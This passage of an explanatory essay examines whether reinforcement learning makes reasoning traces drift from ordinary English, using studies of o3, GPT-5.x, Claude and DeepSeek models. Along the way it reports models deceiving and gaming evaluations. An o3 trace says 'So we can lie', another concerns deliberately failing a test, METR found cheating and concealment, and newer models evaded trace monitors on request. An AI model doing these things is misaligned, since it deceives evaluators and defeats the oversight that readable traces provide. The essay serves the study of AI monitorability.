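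The theorem is compatible with a real trade-off but isn't evidence for one. Sullivan and Koller point out that DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's traces in one language somewhat reduced its performance, which fits their reading. They acknowledge that they haven't yet tested the theorem experimentally.

In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics and tried two ways of keeping it close to the original model, an ordinary KL penalty and tandem training. In tandem training, the model writes each solution together with a frozen copy of the original model. A virtual coin flip decides which of the two writes each word, and the reward depends on the joint solution. The last column of the table shows how improbable the trained model's traces are under the original model, averaged per token, so lower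 numbers mean more predictable text.

| Training | Problems solved within four attempts | Surprise per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.6% | 0.129 |
| GRPO, stopped at step 120 | 53.1% | 0.114 |
| GRPO with a weak KL penalty | 55.2% | 0.131 |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 50.2% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 0.118 |

The strong penalty lowered performance by more than five points. But tandem training recovered most of the predictability and lost less than a point, which is within the margin of error of about two points. So the loss depends on how a developer limits the drift. The frozen copy resembles a remedy from the picture game. Lazaridou and colleagues trained speakers with a listener that didn't adapt, which improved some speakers' results with people.

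This experiment measures distance from the starting model, not from human language, and little of that distance looks like gibberish. The interpretable tokens that ordinary GRPO inflated most included headings, bold labels and horizontal rules.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to its starting point

There is good evidence that outcome-reward training usually moves a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, many times with GRPO without a KL penalty and many times with supervised fine-tuning. They then tested the trained models on unrelated tasks, such as general-knowledge questions and programming. With GRPO, the model's older abilities hardly changed as it learned the new task. With supervised fine-tuning, it reached similar scores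 on the new task but got clearly worse at the old ones.

How much a model forgot depended on how far its outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. This distance accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 per cent in the language models.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the source of the training text. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so each update raises the probability of some outputs it was already fairly likely to produce. Fine-tuning pulls the model towards text from elsewhere, however unlikely the model was to write it. They tested this explanation with a simpler method that learns only from the model's own correct attempts, and it kept the model about as close to its starting point as GRPO did. A method that also used wrong answers,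 but took its examples from an outside source, moved the model about as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

They also prove a theorem. For a right-or-wrong reward, and under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the model

$$\pi^{\dagger}=\arg\min_{\pi\ \text{always right}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

which is the closest to the starting model among all those that are always right. If nothing else restricts the choice of model, this closest one is easy to describe. It drops the wrong attempts and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. If 10 per cent of the starting model's correct attempts contain a burst of gibberish, 10 per cent of the final model's attempts will contain one. This agrees with the average push in GRPO, which leaves harmless nonsense alone.

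By Sullivan and Koller's definition, however, this closest model has drifted infinitely far, even though it writes nothing that the starting model didn't already write. The drift is infinite because the model never gives the wrong answers that people sometimes give.

The two papers are compatible because one describes what a reward permits and the other describes what training tends to produce. The tendency matters more to a developer concerned with real training runs, but the theorem behind it also relies on ideal conditions. It assumes a well-behaved family of models and exact averages. Actual training uses a neural network and estimates averages from a few attempts per question, so it can reinforce nonsense by chance, as described earlier. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know whether the pattern holds at the scale of frontier models.

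Other measurements also suggest that outcome-reward training can leave a model close to where it started. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares models token by token before and after this training. Even without a KL penalty, the probabilities barely changed at more than 80 per cent of positions, and in some cases more than 98 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions. In the tandem experiment, Jiao and colleagues found that the probabilities from an ordinary GRPO model and its starting model overlapped by 95.7 per cent at each step. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning barely affected how well models distilled from R1 follow instructions. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) questions whether KL divergence fully explains forgetting, but it also finds that reinforcement learning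 preserves more of a network's internal mechanisms.

Staying close to the starting model doesn't guarantee readable traces. If training changes 2 per cent of the positions in a 10,000-token trace, that is 200 tokens, enough to make parts of it hard to follow. These studies also measure distance from a starting model that may already have strange habits, and a model that changes little in training will mostly keep them.

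### An experiment on school mathematics

If reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to where it started, something else must explain why traces drift at all. Sullivan and Koller propose that drift depends on whether the task is new to the model. If the model can already do the task some of the time, training only has to make that behaviour more reliable, and the nearest solution leaves the language unchanged. But training on a new task has to find new behaviour, and they expect new ways of writing to come along as a side effect.

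To test this, they trained three small base models on GSM8K, whose word problems come with worked solutions. They trained each model five times with outcome rewards, using the DAPO version of GRPO, and five times by supervised fine-tuning on the worked solutions. Within each set of five runs, only the random seed differed.

Nobody can measure the distance to human language directly, so they measured legibility. They cut each trace at ten points, from the beginning to 90 per cent of the way through, and asked three other small models to guess the answer it was leading to without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's eventual answer, even if that answer was wrong. The method is close to the transfer scores of Roytburg and colleagues, except that those scores required readers to find the correct answer.

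| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Accuracy before training, last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after outcome rewards | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility compared with fine-tuning | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
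| Legibility to the model's other runs, compared with fine-tuning | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

Each legibility figure is the sum of the differences across the cut-off points, not a percentage. A negative number means readers guessed worse from the reward-trained traces. The reward-trained Llama and Gemma wrote less legible traces than their fine-tuned versions, but the reward-trained Qwen did not. Comparing checkpoints with similar accuracy changes the gap little, so it isn't just because the fine-tuned Llama and Gemma are better at mathematics.

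The drift is mild, and nothing in Sullivan and Koller's examples resembles gibberish. In one problem, Lily has made 50 friends and Amy has made 20 more than Lily, and the model must find how many they have together. The reward-trained Gemma works out that Amy has 70, then gives Lily's total as 50 + 50 = 100, adds 20 and gets 120. The answer is right, but the model has labelled twice Lily's number as her total. In another problem, a groomer charges $100 for a dog, less a 30 per cent discount. The reward-trained Llama calls the $100 the cost of the dog and still arrives at $70 for the grooming. Sullivan and Koller see this as a change in what the words refer to. It could also be an ordinary slip by a model that solves fewer than a quarter of the problems.

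A lower score doesn't have to mean less readable text, either, because the score partly measures how early a trace starts working towards the answer. On a problem about DVD sales, the fine-tuned Llama starts calculating immediately. The reward-trained one first restates the facts, beginning with "The number of customers he has on Tuesday is 8". A reader who sees only the first half of each trace will have less of the calculation to work from with the reward-trained model, although every sentence is clear.

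The comparison also uses fine-tuned models as its baseline, rather than the models before training. Fine-tuning moved them towards tidy worked solutions, so it may have made their traces more legible than before. If so, the gap could appear even if outcome rewards had left the language unchanged, as Shenfeld and colleagues would roughly predict.

### Does novelty explain the difference?

Sullivan and Koller classify the models by what they could do before training. An untrained base model doesn't stop after answering a question but makes up another one, and the reward counts only the last answer. Qwen got 41 per cent of the problems right on its first answer but lost the credit by carrying on, and it got another 20 per cent right on its last answer. Learning to stop could therefore account for about two thirds of its improvement from 20 to 79 per cent. Llama and Gemma had combined accuracies,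 counting first and last answers, of only 8 and 3 per cent, and rose to 23 and 12 per cent. Sullivan and Koller take this as a clear sign that these two models discovered new behaviour.

The difference between bringing out existing behaviour and teaching new behaviour is not that clear here. A model that solves 8 per cent of the problems already has some ability to solve them, and making those rare successes more common also brings out existing behaviour. During training, the models made 64 or 128 attempts at each question. At 8 per cent, a group of 64 would contain about five correct attempts on average, which the reward reinforces. Excluding what it gained by stopping, Qwen also improved by 18 percentage points, more than Llama's 15 or Gemma's 9, so if an improvement of that size requires new behaviour, Qwen needed it too.

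The theorem in *RL's Razor* offers some support for a link between difficulty and distance. If the starting model gets a question right with probability $p$, the closest model that always gets it right is $\ln(1/p)$ nats away, which is about 0.5 nats when $p$ is 61 per cent and 2.5 nats when $p$ is 8 per cent. Training on harder questions therefore has to move the model further. But the extra distance comes from no longer producing wrong attempts, so it doesn't by itself imply stranger wording.

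Three models are also too few to separate novelty from the other ways Qwen differs from the other two. Qwen is the largest and had different pretraining data. It was also much more accurate, which matters because a correct solution is probably easier to anticipate than a muddled one.

The last two rows of the table are from a test of whether the five runs of a model drifted in the same direction. Each run's traces were read by the other four runs instead of the outside readers. Reward-trained runs of Llama and Gemma understood each other's traces less well than fine-tuned runs did, and Sullivan and Koller infer that each run developed its own way of writing. If that holds for large models, a developer couldn't rely on a second run of a model, trained on the same tasks, to understand the traces of the run it monitors.

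The comparison again favours fine-tuning. Five models that imitate the same solutions will predict each other's text well, while five that learn from their own attempts will vary more, even if none of them has moved away from ordinary English. However, *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports recurring odd tokens, which are some evidence of such a move.

Sullivan and Koller checked that their models were using the traces by replacing each trace with one of similar length from another question. The probability of the original answer fell by roughly 0.6 for the reward-trained Llamas, 0.4 for the Gemmas and 0.9 for the Qwens. So the somewhat less legible text from Llama and Gemma was still contributing to the answer.

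They acknowledge two limits of the experiment. GSM8K was the only dataset they found that had worked solutions and that all three models could learn by both methods, though they plan to add more datasets. Models this small also don't produce the kind of unreadable text that evaluators have found in frontier models.

Results were more mixed in the 40-task experiment by Yu and colleagues. They scored how clearly a trace points to its answer when the question is left out. This score fell on 17 tasks, but it rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, and larger gains in accuracy generally went with clearer traces. If learning something new made traces harder to follow, the largest gains should go with the least clear traces. The results therefore don't support the novelty hypothesis, but they don't rule it out either, because Yu and colleagues chose tasks that the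 model could already do some of the time, and a large gain on such a task isn't necessarily a new skill.

They also added the clarity score to the reward. The traces became clearer, even by a stricter test that removed restatements of the question, and accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. Clearer traces therefore don't always reduce performance, at least for small models on tasks they can handle. Training data seems to matter too. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026, *Monitorability as a Free Gift*) found that outcome-reward training sometimes makes traces more informative about how a model reaches its answers, particularly when the data are diverse and include instruction-following. These improvements don't depend on how much better the model gets at reasoning.

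## What caused the strange wording in OpenAI's o3 and its successors?

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case of a large reasoning model whose chains of thought moved away from ordinary English. Some passages string together a few overused words without forming a sentence, such as "they soared parted illusions overshadow marinade illusions", which the forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* quotes. Other passages are grammatical but use an ordinary word, such as "watchers", with an unusual meaning. These two patterns probably come from different stages of o3's training.

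### Runs of repeated words

The garbled passages repeat a small set of words, including "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow", "vantage", "parted" and "marinade". According to nostalgebraist, a typical o3 trace on a GPQA question starts out odd but readable and soon fills up with these words. On a question about a ring-shaped molecule, o3 breaks off its analysis of the geometry with "But vantage illusions parted". It then writes "Let's compute", but produces more of the same words instead of a computation, and soon writes "Let's marinade." R1's trace on the same question goes back and forth over the name of a compound, but in plain English.

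The runs can be long. Nostalgebraist gave o3 a phrase of eight such words, beginning with "marinade parted illusions", and told it to work out what they meant. The model counted letters, listed synonyms and tried a simple cipher. It then wrote that the phrase might be nonsense, and in the same passage it repeated one 14-word string of this vocabulary 14 times in a row, added "(lol)", and went back to the puzzle. Nothing in the trace connected this loop with the phrase in the question.

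These words are common in o3's traces. 1a3orn at first suspected that people had picked the published excerpts, perhaps one in a thousand, for their strangeness. Another forum user pointed to an earlier paper by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and colleagues, which compared word frequencies in the traces with those in a 2017 sample of web text. On GPQA, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent as on the web. At that ratio, a word that appears once in 10 million words on the web would appear about once in every 170 in the traces. 1a3orn accepted the correction but remained wary of excerpts that come mostly from safety tests. This is less of a concern for the vocabulary as a whole because, according to the show notes for *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 interview with Schoen on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the odd words increased even faster on ordinary capability tests such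 as GPQA than on safety-related ones.

### Ordinary words with new meanings

Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked the second habit through part of o3's training, when OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and had not yet started any safety training. They ran checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, on the same five test scenarios. They then looked at how each checkpoint used the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", and whether each use referred to something inside or outside the scenario's story. For example, in a scenario where the model keeps a log of measurements, an inspector who reads the log is part of the story, but a program that grades the model's transcript is not.

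These words were rare early in training. As training went on, the model used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the story. The increase in use could just mean that the model was writing more about oversight. The change in what the words referred to is better evidence that their meanings had changed, although it isn't conclusive. "Watchers" still means someone who watches, such as an inspector or a grader. "Scoreboard" and "aggregator" have moved further from their ordinary meanings, since a reader wouldn't normally take either as a name for whatever is judging the model.

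"Redwood" moved furthest from its ordinary meaning. The model used it more often than "OpenAI" across the five scenarios, and in one of them it appeared about 3.5 times per 10,000 tokens. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that it generally related to deception, evaluation or alignment, but it also appeared next to apparently invented tasks with names like "PharmaQualityBot" and "Mine Safety". A monitor that took the word literally would conclude that the model kept thinking about the small research organisation of that name.

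Schoen and Nostalgebraist disagree about what "Myself" means in the traces. The word often has a capital letter in mid-sentence, as in o3's "But Myself (analysis channel) is internal", where the analysis channel is the part of the output that holds the trace. Schoen thinks the model fairly consistently uses "Myself" for the writer of the trace and "ChatGPT" for the assistant that answers the user, but acknowledges that the name "ChatGPT" would turn up anyway, because the model's instructions begin by telling it that it is ChatGPT. Nostalgebraist at first read "Myself" the same way, but later found that most uses were either part of a nonsense run or interchangeable with "I" and "we".

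Such disagreements are hard to settle because the words don't have fixed meanings. According to The Cognitive Revolution's notes on the interview, their meanings shift with context. It is therefore hard to convince a sceptic that a particular trace shows a model planning to deceive someone rather than a model that is merely confused.

### What the earlier checkpoints looked like

Schoen originally thought that capabilities training had caused all of o3's strange wording. He changed his mind after getting access to checkpoints from before safety training. "Myself" and "Redwood" were already common in their traces, but runs like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were much rarer. He concluded that safety training seems to have directly caused the completely degenerate passages in the released o3. This surprised him because OpenAI's papers and statements had given him the impression that safety training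 had little effect on legibility.

The safety method is deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about the developer's safety policies in its trace before it responds. According to OpenAI's system card for o3, the company's models reason this way when they face potentially unsafe prompts. Schoen says the method includes supervised fine-tuning on traces. This fine-tuning acts directly on the wording of the trace, unlike an outcome reward.

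Schoen cautions that the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning on traces must harm legibility. He could release only a few of the earlier traces, so outsiders can't check his estimate of how much rarer the runs were. Comparing a model before and after safety training also captures the combined effect of everything that happened in between. Fine-tuning is a plausible cause because it acts on the trace, but nobody has published a version of o3 that went through the rest of safety training without it.

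It is also unclear how fine-tuning would have done this. The example traces may have contained some repetition, and the model may have learned to produce more of it, as GPT-2 did in the experiments by Li and colleagues. If o3's examples came from a model that already used the word "illusions" often, a few doubled words in them might have been enough. This is a guess, and OpenAI hasn't published the examples.

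The earlier traces show that the vocabulary came before the long runs of nonsense. In one, o3 is working out how to answer a question about whether developers are overseeing it, and writes that "ChatGPT is designed to disclaim illusions of oversight". The wording is odd, but "disclaim" and "illusions" have roughly their normal meanings, and the sentence makes sense. In another, about deliberately failing a test, a readable argument contains the fragment "But overshadow parted illusions". So capabilities training had already produced the favourite words and some nonsense, and safety training seems to have turned an occasional slip into long runs. 1a3orn uses the term "spandrel" for a habit that accompanied success without contributing to it. The term may fit the long runs, but the reward for correct answers apparently didn't produce most of them.

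The repeated words and the changed meanings should be considered separately, though people had treated them as one question. The changed meanings are much better evidence of what outcome-reward training does to language, because they developed during that training and before any safety training. Most of the repeated words appeared later, so they are weak evidence.

### Was o3 hiding something?

*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues instead that o3's traces look as though training had optimised them to be illegible to "the watchers", and that they may have formed under adversarial pressure. It cites passages where the model seems to lose its way and writes things like "I'm going insane. Let's step back." It also mentions a paper OpenAI published around the time of o3's release, which warned against training on the chain of thought. The concern is that a model punished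 in training for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it.

The post presents this as a suspicion, and the evidence doesn't fit it well. If o3 had learned strange wording to hide misbehaviour, the wording should be most common where there is something to hide, but it is more common on chemistry and physics questions than in safety tests. The traces are also very open about misbehaviour. One example that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published includes the
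words "So we can lie" in a passage about whether anyone can check the model's answers. Strong pressure to conceal the model's intentions would presumably have removed such plain statements before it produced strange wording like "marinade".

### Is drifting language the default?

Schoen thinks that a model trained with outcome rewards will drift away from the ordinary meanings of words unless the developer acts to prevent it. He expects its vocabulary to shift gradually until people can no longer rely on the trace to spot misbehaviour. He doesn't claim that models will invent an alien language or write long runs of nonsense, and he thinks that easy countermeasures probably exist. Besides o3, he cites the mixed languages and repetition that DeepSeek reported in R1-Zero, and the gibberish that Meta's team saw while training its Code World Model.

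Nostalgebraist and 1a3orn regard o3 as an outlier. Nostalgebraist has read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and several other model families, and finds them all much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. If o3's style were the default, another developer who used a simple recipe and ignored legibility should have produced it too. R1-Zero's training was close to such a recipe, but nostalgebraist recalls its traces as much more legible than o3's, even those from before o3's safety training. On this view, rewarding the final answer does little to determine the language of the trace, which depends more on the details of the training setup and on how the model wrote before reinforcement learning.

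1a3orn also argues that odd words in GPT-5 don't count as a second independent case, because OpenAI's later models are closely related to o3. The only other evidence for truly unreadable traces that 1a3orn knew of was Jose's paper, whose result for R1 has since failed to replicate. 1a3orn had read hundreds of traces from models such as Ling, MiniMax and DeepSeek without finding anything similar. 1a3orn also thinks that special senses for words like "watchers" are just jargon and fall well short of a new language.

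Schoen replies that we can learn nothing from most of these readable models, because outsiders don't know what their developers did to the traces. A company may have fine-tuned a model on tidy examples, rewarded readable reasoning, or started from the cleaned-up traces of an older model. DeepSeek's measures to keep R1 readable are public. It fine-tuned the model on readable traces and later rewarded it for keeping to one language.

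Nostalgebraist objects that this makes the claim impossible to test, because Schoen can count any unreadable model as support and attribute any readable one to a hidden countermeasure. Schoen did this with R1, first citing Jose's paper as evidence that its traces were illegible, and later saying that its legible traces proved little because DeepSeek had intervened. Nostalgebraist also points out that the only publicly known intervention on o3's traces, the fine-tuning during safety training, made them less legible. So there is little reason to assume that unseen interventions at a dozen other companies all made traces more legible.

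Schoen answers that these are different interventions. Fine-tuning on safety reasoning isn't meant to make traces pleasant to read, while a reward for helpful-sounding text in the trace directly affects its style. He considers R1 consistent with his view, because R1-Zero had problems that DeepSeek deliberately tried to remove, and some remained. The claim that some remained relies on Jose's data for R1, which Jose no longer defends. The point about R1-Zero still holds, but repetition and mixed languages aren't semantic drift, so it doesn't quite support the specific claim that meanings change by default.

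Nostalgebraist is right that readable models should count as some evidence against the view that o3's problem is the default. If every developer without the problem must have used a countermeasure, the countermeasures are so common or so easy that "default" has little practical meaning. But the survey of other model families has a gap too, because some drift is hard to spot. A reader would notice runs of "illusions" on the first page, whereas Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual reading to find "watchers" and "scoreboard", even with checkpoints to compare. Someone who reads a few hundred traces from Kimi or GLM and finds normal-looking English may have missed the kind of drift Schoen has in mind. Nostalgebraist allows for this by calling the other models "(seemingly)" legible.

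Both sides could therefore be partly right if mild changes of meaning are common and o3 is an extreme case. A developer could test this by taking a model with clean traces, training it with outcome rewards alone, and tracking what its common words refer to across saved checkpoints. If the meanings held steady in several such runs, that would be strong evidence against Schoen's view. Sullivan and Koller's school-mathematics experiment is a small step in this direction, but it used tiny models and measured how well readers could guess answers, not what words referred to.

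### What Claude can tell us

Anthropic's Claude models have played a large part in this argument because their traces are unusually clear. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it used to supervise traces directly during reinforcement learning and stopped with the Claude 4.5 models. These later models still learned from earlier models' traces through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

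This looked like a useful natural experiment. If large-scale reinforcement learning always made traces illegible unless training directly penalized illegibility, the newer Claude models should have been harder to read than the older ones, and nostalgebraist saw no sign of that. The most obvious explanation was that a model that begins reinforcement learning with a clear style of reasoning may keep it. That would also fit the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to where it started.

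Anthropic then disclosed that it had accidentally sent the traces of several recent models to the grader in some share of their training episodes. The grader, which scores each attempt, had no instructions about what to do with the traces. It could have ignored them or given slightly higher scores to attempts with sensible-looking reasoning. The newer models are therefore no longer a clean case of training without pressure on the trace.

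Training pressure can also reach a trace indirectly. The same network writes the trace and the final answer, so training that rewards a polite, clear answer may change how the model writes in general. Researchers call this spillover. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research initially disagreed with Schoen about how much pressure Claude's traces had been under. He later guessed that spillover had affected all of Anthropic's models, and that every one of them may in effect have had significant training on its traces.

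Learning from older Claude traces could still explain most of the clarity, so Schoen goes too far in treating the disclosure as a reason to give up the good-starting-point explanation. Nostalgebraist notes that an occasional look by a grader with no instructions is a weak intervention, and that nobody can be sure which direction its effect went, especially after fine-tuning moved o3 in a direction that Schoen didn't expect. The disclosure mainly means that Claude's example can't settle the question for either side.

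### GPT-5 and the models that followed it

The odd vocabulary persisted after o3, with "marinade" and "illusions" appearing in published excerpts from GPT-5. The evaluation organisation METR also found that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being tested, but attributed the test to other organisations, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that GPT-5 may have been using "Redwood" as a general word for such tests, rather than misidentifying who wrote them.

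In November 2025, METR examined 81 transcripts with visible traces from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. It found several instances of what it calls non-standard language, similar to GPT-5's, and limited evidence that they were less common than in GPT-5. One trace is about whether to reuse known solutions to programming problems without checking them, and it includes the warning that some may be invalid "due to banned crates or code illusions". "Illusions" seems to be meaningful here, and probably refers to code that only appears to work. The sentence is much easier to follow than o3's runs of the same word, although a reader still has to guess what the word means.

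OpenAI assured METR that it had put no direct training pressure on this model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces. METR did not verify this independently. The assurance also doesn't explain why the language became more normal, if it did, because fine-tuning on example traces could change a model's wording a great deal without any pressure to hide anything.

The trend since then hasn't been a steady improvement. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex passes on measurements by Apollo Research, which tested a near-final version of the model:

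| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin script | In a trace of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (a version called Robin Alpha) | 0.012% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 55 |

That is about 34 times GPT-5's rate. The foreign words often fitted the English around them, but they were more frequent when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops. The measure doesn't count switches to languages in Latin script, such as Spanish, or English words with changed meanings. So GPT-5.3-Codex clearly mixed languages more than its predecessors, but this doesn't show that it had more of o3's particular problems.

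Schoen sees the new habit as evidence for his view, which predicts that some kind of oddity will keep appearing. Explaining the oddities by training accidents requires one accident for o3's words and another for GPT-5.3-Codex's foreign words. Nostalgebraist thinks the pattern points to OpenAI, whose models tend to pick up verbal reflexes and overuse them, even outside their traces. For instance, one chat version of GPT-5.2 often announced how it was about to handle a tense conversation, with headings such as "I want to say this gently (but firmly)". Nostalgebraist concedes that this explanation came after the fact. Still, training that ignores the trace does not easily explain reflexes in the final answers, because OpenAI does train the answers for style.

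### Did later models inherit o3's habits?

1a3orn suggests that OpenAI saved time by using o3's traces in the mid-training of the GPT-5 models. A model that learns to reason by predicting o3's text will also learn its odd words, and may then pass them on to the next generation. On this account, the odd words in GPT-5 needn't come from its own reinforcement learning, and they could persist until OpenAI cleans the traces it reuses.

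The shared vocabulary fits this explanation well, since two models would be unlikely to settle on "marinade" independently. But a forum user suggested that o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max may all have the same base model, which could also explain the overlap. In the SPAR experiments, separate training runs from the same starting model ended up with some of the same nonsense tokens, so a common starting point can be enough to produce shared words. OpenAI hasn't said which explanation is right.

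It's also unclear why a company would reuse strange traces without filtering them. If nearly every o3 trace contained some odd wording, as the same user speculated, strict filtering would have left very little to train on, and light filtering would have left odd wording in the training data. Foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex are harder to explain by inheritance, since the two earlier models that Apollo measured hardly used any. Something in that model's own training presumably increased them.

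If OpenAI's models inherited their strange wording from earlier models, there is less reason to treat each one as separate evidence about outcome-reward training. Likewise, if Claude's clear style passed from one generation to the next, a dozen readable Claude models are closer to one observation than to twelve.

### OpenAI's models in 2026

Some signs suggest that OpenAI's traces became more conventional over time. Schoen says those of the newer GPT-5 models read much more like a helpful assistant's prose. The paper behind OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* includes two traces from GPT-5.2. The user who raised the point about base models found none of o3's strange words in them, though their general style still resembled o3's. Two traces are too few to estimate how common the words are.

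Evaluators of the most recent models have published more about what the traces reveal than about their wording. METR (2026), which had access to the raw traces of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, found substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment. It also found that the model's bad tendencies, such as cheating and concealing misbehaviour, showed up fairly overtly. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, which would have pushed the model to conceal its intentions. The traces must have been readable enough to be useful, but METR gives no count of odd words to compare with GPT-5.

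OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports no evidence that the model conceals reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. It also reports that models of this class could evade the company's trace monitors when testers told them to, though probably mostly on tasks that need little reasoning. The first finding is reassuring about deliberate codes, but it doesn't rule out semantic drift, because a word like "watchers" can change its meaning without the model concealing anything.

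How much the models write may now matter more than their vocabulary, because a short trace in perfect English can leave out more than a long one with some strange words. In November 2026, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported on an OpenAI study which found that models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra can increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out the intermediate steps in detail. The study attributes this to greater ability, but also to training methods, architecture and efforts to save computing power.

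Schoen goes further, arguing in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution that messy, jargon-filled reasoning is a better sign than polished prose because it suggests that the developer put little pressure on the trace. One would expect polished reasoning from a model that has learned to make its thinking look acceptable. METR makes a similar argument about behaviour. It says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. Both arguments depend on knowing how a model was trained. A clear trace could come from a good starting point, from cleaned-up examples or from pressure to look good, and only the last is a reason to trust it less.

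## Is the odd language an efficient code or borrowed human shorthand?

Some people expect traces to move away from English towards a denser language that would look like gibberish to us but carry more reasoning per token. Outcome-reward training might gradually produce such a language, because it favours whatever leads to right answers and many developers also subtract a little reward for long traces.

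The efficient-code hypothesis predicts that an odd passage should take fewer tokens than a plain one with the same content, and that odd traces should lead to right answers more often than plain ones. The second prediction has little support so far, since Jose found almost no correlation between how legible a trace was and whether its answer was right. Runs like "disclaim disclaim illusions" also fit the hypothesis badly, because repeating a word uses extra tokens and adds no obvious information.

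1a3orn also doubts the premise, because people rarely invent a language to solve a problem. Lojban, a language built to be less ambiguous than ordinary speech, has played no part in important scientific discoveries. The notation of calculus did help, but it is a small addition to existing languages. Forum users replied that the comparison with people is misleading. A person has to work hard to create a language, whereas training constantly adjusts how a model represents every token. People also have to make themselves understood, but nothing forces a trace to be understandable. These replies make a private language seem possible, but showing that it would be more efficient requires counting tokens.

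### The shorthand of DeepSeek V3.2

In 2026, 1a3orn did this for V3.2, a later DeepSeek model. DeepSeek had trained it with a penalty for long traces, so an efficient code might well appear in it. The test questions were logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals. A program can generate any number of these puzzles, so the model had almost certainly not seen them before.

V3.2 begins its traces in fairly complete sentences and becomes terser as it goes on. It uses "is" and "are" less and increasingly leaves out the space after a comma. It also abbreviates the animals' names, and this is where the hypothesis runs into trouble:

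| Full wording | Tokens | Shorthand | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |
| A later passage with the names written out | 89 | The same passage as V3.2 wrote it | 92 |

A common word usually has its own token, while a rare string like "Dg" may need two, so abbreviating saves letters but not tokens. This helps a person scribbling notes, who has to write every letter, but it doesn't reduce the computation a model does, which depends on the number of tokens. V3.2 is probably imitating the way people write when they work through a problem quickly.

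The comparison covers one passage and a difference of three tokens, so it doesn't show that all of V3.2's terseness is wasted. Leaving out small words does save tokens. "Dog before cat" is about half as long as "The dog is before the cat". The length penalty may have made the model write more like someone taking notes, and the abbreviations may have appeared because people taking notes also abbreviate. In that case, training selected a human style that was already in the model, and only some of that style's habits save tokens.

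V3.2 occasionally drops a Chinese word into an English trace, despite the reward for staying in one language. The words usually make sense, such as the one for "at least". But stray Chinese in other traces sometimes contains what look like typing errors. One trace had 也不知到, which is meaningless, where the sense called for 也不知道, roughly "don't know either". The last characters differ, but both are pronounced *dào*. Many people type Chinese by spelling out the sound and choosing a character from a list, so they can easily pick the wrong one. A model doesn't use a keyboard, which suggests that it picked up the error from human text rather than inventing a code.

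1a3orn takes such slips as a sign that the model is imitating the quick notes of bilingual people. The slips are good evidence that the model learned from human text, but they don't show which texts, because the examples are few and ordinary Chinese web pages contain the same mistakes.

None of this makes the shorthand readable. Schoen compares o3's traces from before safety training to notes he types on his phone, which are full of habits nobody else could follow. 1a3orn expects traces to get denser but thinks they can do so in ordinary English, since a good essay contains far more information per sentence than a typical trace. 1a3orn's evidence concerns clipped English and stray Chinese, and it doesn't explain "marinade" and "overshadow", which aren't shorter than the obvious alternatives or typical of anyone's notes.

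### Where "wait" came from

Reasoning models often write "wait" before they recheck a step. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI presented this as a habit R1-Zero had developed through reinforcement learning. The word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. One trace reads "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek-AI also doubled the maximum trace length at step 8,200, so the later increase may not have come from training alone.

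Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word through the training histories of open models. They sampled answers to problems from MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, from 120 models and checkpoints, and counted how often "wait" occurred per 1,000 tokens. Then they grouped the models by how developers had trained them:

| Training | Models that write "wait" | Median per 1,000 tokens |
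|---|---|---|
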